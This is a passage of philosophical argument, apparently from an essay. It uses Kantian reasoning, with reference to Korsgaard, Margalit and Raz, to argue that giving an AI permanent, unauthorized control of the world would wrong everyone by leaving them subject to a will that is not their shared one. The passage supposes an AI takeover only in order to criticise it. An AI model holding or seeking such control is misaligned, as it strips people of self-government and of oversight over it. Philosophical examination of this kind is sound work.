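A body that doesn't yet exist cannot hold a right, but people can still wrong one another by preventing it from forming. If ten families have promised to build a school together and one of them secretly sells the land, that family wrongs the other nine, even though the school doesn't exist yet. Similarly, anyone who gave an AI permanent control of the world would wrong everyone else by preventing them from doing what, on Korsgaard's argument, they are all committed to doing.

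For Kant, a person is free only if she is not subject to somebody else's will, and a state leaves its citizens free because its laws express a will they share. An AI that nobody had authorized could perhaps give people the assurance that Kant wanted, by protecting everyone's rights impartially, but however well it treated them, it would leave them subject to something other than their shared will. Unlike Margalit and Raz's defence of self-government, this objection doesn't depend on whether anybody would feel humiliated, and it would still hold if people were painlessly cured of the wish to rule. But this freedom belongs to each person, so the complaint would too, rather than to humanity as a group.
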